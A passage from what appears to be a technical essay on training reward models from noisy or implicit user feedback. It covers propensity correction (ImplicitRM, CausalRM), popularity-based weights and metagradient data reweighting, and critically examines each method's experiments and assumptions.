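Developers seldom know the propensities. Wang and colleagues propose ImplicitRM, which learns them together with the reward. Two small networks on top of a frozen language model read the same prompt and reply. One predicts the chance $\hat y$ that a reader is satisfied, and the other predicts the chance $\hat t$ that the reader acts on it. If the reply was not copied, the probability that the reader was satisfied anyway is

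$$\frac{\hat y\,(1-\hat t)}{1-\hat y\,\hat t}$$

For the factual answer, with $\hat y = 0.8$ and $\hat t = 0.3$, this probability is 74%. ImplicitRM uses 0.74 as a soft label each time a user doesn't copy the answer, and 1 each time a user does. It updates the propensity network in a similar way, then recalculates the labels. This alternation resembles the Dawid-Skene procedure.

Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. But copies alone aren't enough to tell whether the probabilities are correct. A copy rate of 24% could mean that 80% of readers are satisfied and 30% of those copy the answer, or that 30% are satisfied and 80% of those copy it. If ImplicitRM starts by assuming the second case, it gives each reader who didn't copy the answer a label of 0.08. The average label over all readers is then 0.30, which matches the assumption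 even if 80% of readers are actually satisfied.

The formulas also treat the two networks alike, so nothing in the loss determines which one represents satisfaction. A developer could use outside knowledge to settle this, for example by assuming that the propensity depends only on the type of answer, while satisfaction depends on its content. ImplicitRM doesn't make such an assumption, since both networks receive the same input.

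It still did well on three datasets of rated replies. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that each model explains.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing copies treated as dislikes | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| SelectMix, a method for noisy labels | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
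| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

SelectMix had a lower average absolute error than ImplicitRM on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The poor results for inverse-propensity weighting are weak evidence about the corrected click loss above because, as Wang and colleagues explain, the versions they tested still treated missing copies as dislikes.

The copies in these tests were simulated. Wang and colleagues split the ratings at the median into satisfied and dissatisfied. They treated satisfied readers as always disposed to act and dissatisfied readers as disposed to act half the time, though the second setting had no effect on the recorded data because dissatisfied readers never left a copy. They then randomly adjusted which satisfied readers left a copy, to reach a chosen overall share. All satisfied readers had the same chance of leaving one, whatever kind of answer they had read. The tests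 therefore show that ImplicitRM works well when signals are missing, but they don't include the difference between factual and conversational answers that motivates the method.

When the researchers froze ImplicitRM's propensity network, its $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.787 to 0.646. They take this as evidence that propensities vary between replies. Given how they created the data, the score more likely fell because the frozen network had the wrong values. Comparing ImplicitRM with a version that uses one correct propensity for all replies would show whether letting it vary helps.

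The researchers also used the reward models to train two language models to avoid harmful replies. On the safety test HarmBench, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.926 with ImplicitRM, compared with 0.906 for the best rival and 0.838 with a reward model that treated missing signals as dislikes. These tests count any refusal of a harmful request as safe and don't measure whether the models became less helpful.

### When the feedback is also wrong

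Propensity weighting multiplies mistakes along with real signals. Suppose 1% of dissatisfied readers copy an answer by accident, or 2 or 3 of the 250 dissatisfied readers in each group. If the developer treats these accidental copies as signs of satisfaction, the estimated share of satisfied readers rises from 80% to about 81% for the factual answer, but to about 87% for the conversational one.

A developer who knows the accident rate can correct for it. If a share $s$ of readers is satisfied, the propensity is $e$, and a share $f$ of dissatisfied readers copy by mistake, the copy rate is $c = es + f(1-s)$. Solving for $s$ gives

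$$s = \frac{c - f}{e - f}$$

For the conversational answer, $c = 0.026$, $e = 0.03$ and $f = 0.01$, so the formula recovers 80%. The estimate becomes less certain as the accident rate approaches the propensity, because the denominator shrinks.

In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) combine a correction for wrong feedback with inverse-propensity weights to address users who respond mainly when they feel strongly about a reply. They report gains of 49.2% on the safety test WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. Their reward-modeling tests also use HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain ratings rather than logged clicks, copies or upvotes, so the feedback was presumably simulated here as well. Neither method has therefore been shown to recover satisfaction from the behavior of real chatbot users.

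### Popularity as a stand-in for propensity

Recommender researchers often estimate propensities from popularity, assuming that people are more likely to have come across popular items. They commonly make an item's propensity proportional to a power of its number of interactions, $N^\gamma$. Onishi, Hayashi and Kamigaito (2025), in *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders*, argue that this penalizes popular items too heavily. If nearly everybody knows two films, a difference in their viewing figures probably reflects how many people like each one.

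They instead use a logistic function of the logarithm of $N + 1$. The resulting weight simplifies to

$$w = 1 + \left(\frac{M}{N+1}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $M$ is the geometric mean of the smallest and largest values of $N+1$, and $\beta$ now controls how strongly the weight depends on popularity. Suppose these values run from 10 to 100,000, so $M$ is 1,000. With $\gamma$ and $\beta$ both at 0.5, the weights relative to that of the most popular item are:

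| $N+1$ | Power law | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 |

The added 1 in the formula keeps the weights of popular items close together. Unlike popularity-aware denoising, the formula can raise a rare item's weight well above 1.

Onishi and colleagues apply the weight to the training target, so the model learns to predict $w$ instead of 1 for a recorded interaction. In their linear models, this has the same effect as multiplying each item's finished score by its weight. A developer can therefore change the weights without retraining.

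They tested the method on film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix and on a dataset of songs. The number of different films in users' top 100 recommendations rose by over 280% on MovieLens and by about 150% on Netflix, without a loss of accuracy. They chose $\beta$ to increase variety without significantly reducing accuracy, which partly explains why accuracy didn't fall. The test interactions were also selectively recorded. If people had seldom come across a rare film that would suit them, the test would often count recommending it as a mistake. Accuracy on such data can show that the method is practical, but not that its propensities are right.

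An item can have few interactions because few people saw it or because few people liked it, and the formula doesn't distinguish the two. If it were applied to how often users copy chatbot replies, it would give the same high weight to a good conversational answer copied 30 times as to a bad factual answer copied equally often. To distinguish them, a developer needs to find out how satisfied people were when they left no signal, for instance by asking a random sample of readers. But a survey that found 1,000 satisfied readers of conversational answers would include only about 30 who had copied one, so the measured propensity to copy would have a relative error of 18%.

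## Can the weights be learned from a small trusted dataset?

Every weighting formula depends on a guess about what makes a signal unreliable, and these guesses can conflict. Ren, Zeng and colleagues point out in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) that methods for wrong labels favor examples with low training loss, while methods for rare cases favor examples with high loss. If a dataset has both wrong labels and rare cases, a developer can't tell from the loss alone how to weight an example. Ren and colleagues propose collecting a small set of trusted examples and choosing the weights that make the trained model perform best on that set.

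### Two nested problems

The inner problem is to train a reward model on the large dataset with given weights. The outer problem is to find the weights that give the trained model the lowest loss on the trusted comparisons:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; L_{\text{trusted}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on training comparison $i$ and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. Researchers compute the metagradient, the slope of the trusted loss with respect to every weight at once, because retraining the model to test each weight separately would take far too long.

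Ren and colleagues look ahead by one training step. Let $g_i$ be the slope of the loss on training example $i$, and $g_T$ the average slope on the trusted examples. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the trusted loss by about

$$-\eta \sum_i w_i\; g_i \cdot g_T$$

so more weight on an example helps if its slope points the same way as the trusted slope. Ren and colleagues make each weight proportional to $g_i \cdot g_T$, replace negative values with zero, and repeat this at every step. Training takes about three times as long.

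The reward model that uses only answer length predicts that longer answers win 65% of the time. Suppose they win only 50% of the trusted comparisons. The trusted slope is then $0.65 - 0.50 = 0.15$. The slope is −0.35 for a training pair that the longer answer won and 0.65 for one that the shorter answer won. Multiplying each by the trusted slope gives about −0.05 and 0.10, so pairs won by the shorter answer gain weight until the predicted rate reaches 50%. These weights depend on which answer won, but here the developer has chosen the trusted set to define what the reward should measure.

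The method works only while the model still makes errors on the trusted set, because $g_T$ shrinks to zero as those errors disappear. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* that in very wide networks the weights first rise to 1 on correct labels and fall to 0 on wrong ones. Once the model fits the trusted set closely, wrong labels can regain weight.

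### Looking back through a whole training run

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, calculate the metagradient through all of training instead of one step:

1. Train the model with the current weights, saving its state along the way.
2. Calculate how a small change in the final parameters would change the trusted loss.
3. Go back through training one step at a time. At each step, calculate how a change in the parameters would carry through to the end, and how each weight affects that step.
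4. Add up the effects of each weight over all steps, and adjust the weights to lower the trusted loss.

Saving every state would take too much memory, so Engstrom and colleagues save a few and rerun parts of training to recover the rest. For 1,000 steps, this could mean saving about 30 states at a time and doing about as much computation as four training runs. They also had to modify the training procedure, because ordinary training often produces infinite or useless metagradients.

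### Learned weights on Arena votes

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, applied metagradients to reward models. Their main dataset has 155,577 votes from Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots. They removed ties. The trusted set has 6,796 comparisons in mathematics, science and coding, with labels from qualified annotators or from checking the mathematics. Another 6,796 comparisons formed the test set. They usually divided each training run into ten segments and updated the data weights after each segment, using the metagradient through it.

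A reward model with 0.5 billion parameters had a test loss of 0.663 with equal weights and 0.557 with learned weights. A model that gives both replies the same reward has a loss of 0.693, so the reward model had learned very little about these comparisons from the unweighted votes.

Driss and colleagues report the loss for this test but not the accuracy, so it is unclear how many more pairs the model ranks correctly. A model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly, always by a margin of 0.13, has a loss of 0.663. Widening every margin to 1.1 would be a useful improvement and would lower the loss to 0.562, but the model would still rank 75% of pairs correctly.

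Other experiments used a trusted set of 3,000 Arena votes on expert-level prompts. When Driss and colleagues mixed in 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, the learned weights on those votes fell, and performance recovered in almost all cases. They also tried labels from Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with the human voters on 68% of pairs. Adding 110,000 of these labels to 45,000 human votes did not improve on the human votes alone when all had equal weight, but with learned weights the mixture gave the best result.

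The weights can also overfit. When Driss and colleagues used all 155,577 votes with the expert trusted set, the first few updates improved the test loss, but later ones made it worse. This is unsurprising, since there were more than 50 adjustable weights for every trusted comparison.

### Selecting pairs or training on the trusted set

A developer can also use the trusted set to choose which training examples to keep. Three existing methods (TRAK, TracIn and influence functions) estimate how much each example helps on the trusted set, and the developer keeps the examples with the highest scores. The table gives the loss on the science and coding test.

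| Method | Loss, keeping 90% | Loss, keeping 10% | Kept pairs won by the shorter reply, keeping 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.619 | 1.023 | 45.3% |
| Influence functions | 0.627 | 1.764 | 57.2% |
| TracIn | 0.643 | 1.739 | 80.6% |

Learned weights reached 0.578 in this comparison. Looking ahead only one step, as Ren and colleagues do, worked much worse than using longer segments, but longer segments require a lot of compute. With 77,000 votes, learning the weights took about 58 GPU-hours to reach a loss that no other method matched with less compute.

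Reward models trained on the pairs kept by the strictest cutoffs did worse than guessing. Driss and colleagues' figures show that these cutoffs skewed the kept preferences toward shorter responses, although they write that the skew was toward longer ones. The shorter response won 40.3% of all pairs and 80.6% of those that TracIn kept. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to penalize length. The skew can't be the whole explanation, because influence functions had a much smaller skew than TracIn but a slightly higher loss. The researchers also repeated the kept pairs to make every training run equally long, so a model given a 10% subset trained on it ten times and may have memorized it.

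A developer could instead train directly on the trusted comparisons. Driss and colleagues tested this with about 33,000 Arena votes and different numbers of trusted science and coding comparisons. For every number they tried, using 250 of the trusted comparisons to learn the weights and adding the rest to the training data gave a lower test loss than adding all of them to the training data.

They also prove, for a simplified linear model, that selecting data can beat fine-tuning on a small trusted set. In this setting, half the training labels have a small systematic error, and fine-tuning on a few trusted examples can't fully undo what the model learned from those labels. With enough training data, even four trusted examples suffice to select a subset that gives nearly perfect predictions. But the proof assumes the developer can find the best possible subset, which a metagradient method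 may not do.

### Predicting a weight from the text

A separate weight for every vote is useless for votes that arrive later. Driss and colleagues therefore also learned a rule that calculates the weight from the text:

$$w = \log\left(1 + e^{\,a \cdot \phi + b}\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is an embedding, a list of 4,608 numbers that represents the prompt and the two replies. The metagradient now adjusts only the 4,608 coefficients in $a$ and the constant $b$, however many votes there are. The rule did about as well as separate weights.

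The learned weights also worked for larger models. Driss and colleagues learned weights with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, then used them unchanged to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Both kinds of weight did better than equal weights at every size. A rule learned on 45,000 votes and 5,000 science and coding pairs also helped when they applied it to the full set of 155,577 votes.

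This is somewhat surprising, since Gao and colleagues found that larger models benefit from harder pairs. Perhaps the learned weights mainly reflect subject matter and bad votes, which matter at any size. In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) found something similar for ordinary text. They learned a scoring model using 400-million-parameter language models, and it helped train models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters. It gave low scores to wrongly encoded characters, scanning errors and irrelevant text, which are bad training data for a model of any size.

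### Ranking chatbots

The outer goal doesn't have to resemble the training loss. Driss and colleagues wanted the average reward of each chatbot's replies to rank the chatbots in the same order as Arena's votes do. A rank jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful slope. They replaced it with a smooth version:

$$\text{rank}_i = 1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_j - s_i}{\tau}\right)$$

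where $s_i$ is the average reward of chatbot $i$. With $\tau = 0.1$, two chatbots whose averages differ by 0.1 get ranks of 1.27 and 1.73.

| Training loss | Goal for the weights | Rank correlation | Average error in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | none (equal weights) | 0.541 | 7.91 |
| Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry | 0.565 | 7.67 |
| Ranking | none (equal weights) | 0.325 | 9.05 |
| Bradley-Terry | Ranking | 0.625 | 7.31 |

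Using the ranking goal only to choose the weights worked best, and training directly on it worked worst. Over nine other splits, each testing on chatbots left out of training, the median correlation rose from 0.83 with equal weights to 0.95 with learned weights.

One likely reason is that the Bradley-Terry loss only compares replies to the same prompt, so a chatbot's average reward can depend on which prompts it answered. The ranking goal penalizes these differences between prompts. The differences cancel out when a language model chooses among replies to one prompt, so a better ranking of chatbots doesn't guarantee a better reward for training a chatbot. Driss and colleagues did not test the reward models by using them to train one.

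### Can consistency replace trusted data?

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, learn weights for DPO without any trusted labels. They first show what ideal weights would do. If a share $p$ of people prefers A but errors change the recorded share to $q$, the weights on votes for A and B should satisfy

$$\frac{w_A}{w_B} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}$$

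If 80% of people prefer A and a random 20% of labels are reversed, 68% of the recorded labels favor A. Labels for A then need 1.88 times the weight of labels for B to recover the 80% share.

Since $p$ is unknown, Qu and colleagues train a small network to predict the weight from the language model's implicit rewards for the two replies. They train it so that the language model still prefers the same reply when they translate the prompt into Chinese and back into English. They use the language model's preference under the original prompt as the label for the rewritten one, and count only pairs on which the language model is at least 60% confident.

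They tested this on Reddit summaries and chatbot dialogues after reversing 20% to 40% of the training labels at random. The trusted sets had 256 pairs for summaries and 512 for dialogues. GPT-5.1 compared each method's replies to 800 prompts with those of ordinary DPO, and the table gives wins minus losses in percentage points. The fixed rule sets the weight to $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the model's margin for the recorded winner.

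| Task and reversed labels | Fixed rule | Trusted pairs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 44.3 | 41.4 | 47.6 |
| Summaries, 30% | 53.0 | 52.4 | 52.6 |
| Summaries, 40% | 36.5 | 52.9 | 49.5 |
| Dialogues, 20% | 45.0 | 41.0 | 44.9 |
| Dialogues, 30% | 49.4 | 59.0 | 60.8 |
| Dialogues, 40% | 20.0 | 22.9 | 24.0 |

With 800 prompts and one run per setting, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Consistency and trusted pairs did about equally well, and consistency clearly beat the fixed rule in two of the six settings.

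Consistency favors easy pairs, meaning those with a large margin. The confidence requirement excludes any pair with a margin below 0.41. When Qu and colleagues checked this requirement with a model trained on the original labels, 71% of summary pairs and 56% of dialogue pairs passed. The learned weights also rise mainly with the model's margin for the recorded winner, so they act much like a cutoff that keeps low-loss pairs. The consistency loss keeps falling as margins widen, so it rewards confidence even where people disagree.

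The fixed rule, which is also the network's starting point, can turn a slight majority into near certainty. Suppose 60% of people prefer A. If the model favors A by a margin of $m$, votes for A get $e^m$ times the weight of votes for B. The best margin would then have to satisfy $m = 0.41 + m$, which is impossible, so training keeps widening the margin. The network can learn a flatter rule, but the consistency goal does little to preserve minority preferences. A model that always prefers the longer reply would also be perfectly consistent, because rewriting the prompt doesn't change the length of the replies.

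The experiments can't reveal this problem because they reversed labels at random, which makes a label that contradicts the model likely to be wrong. Even so, the method barely distinguished correct labels from reversed ones in the hardest setting, where 40% of dialogue labels were reversed. Correct labels had an average weight of 0.519 and reversed ones 0.498.

### What is missing from the trusted set?

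When weights are learned from trusted data, the developer's choice of comparisons determines which cases influence them. Part of the science and coding set comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which excludes pairs with large disagreements because they may be "overly subjective". For the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), the vendor and researchers excluded about half of the annotations. Such filtering is a reasonable way to find reliable labels, but it removes many contested cases.

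In the length example, weights learned from a trusted set with only easy pairs would make the model overrate longer answers on hard prompts. Labeling one reply as the winner of a contested pair causes a similar problem. Votes for A and B have opposite gradients, so a trusted label for A lowers the weight of every similar vote for B, whether that vote is a mistake or a real minority preference.

A small trusted dataset may contain very few examples of rare cases. Of the 8,857 coding comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 38% involve Python, while Rust, R and Bash each account for about 1%, or about 90 pairs. Splitting the data evenly between a trusted set and a test set would leave about 45 pairs in each of these rare languages for learning the weights.

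The methods differ in how they weight a training pair that is unlike any trusted pair. Ren and colleagues' method gives it a weight near zero because its slope has little in common with the trusted slope. Driss and colleagues start each pair's separate weight at 1, so this pair would mostly keep its influence. Their text-based rule would give it whatever weight its embedding implies.

Driss and colleagues show that bot votes lose weight, but they don't break down the weights or the test loss by how rare a prompt is or how much people disagree about it. Their test pairs also come from the same sources as the trusted pairs, so cases missing from the trusted pairs are probably missing from the test pairs too. A separate test on rare and contested prompts would show whether learned weights give them too little influence.

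*Maximising the Utility of Validation Sets for Imbalanced Noisy-label Meta-learning* (2022) proposes a partial remedy for rare cases. Its method chooses a balanced trusted set in which every training example that seems correctly labeled gains weight from at least one trusted example. For contested cases, a developer could collect several votes on each trusted pair and use the vote shares as soft labels. Weights that exaggerated the majority would then increase the loss on the trusted set.
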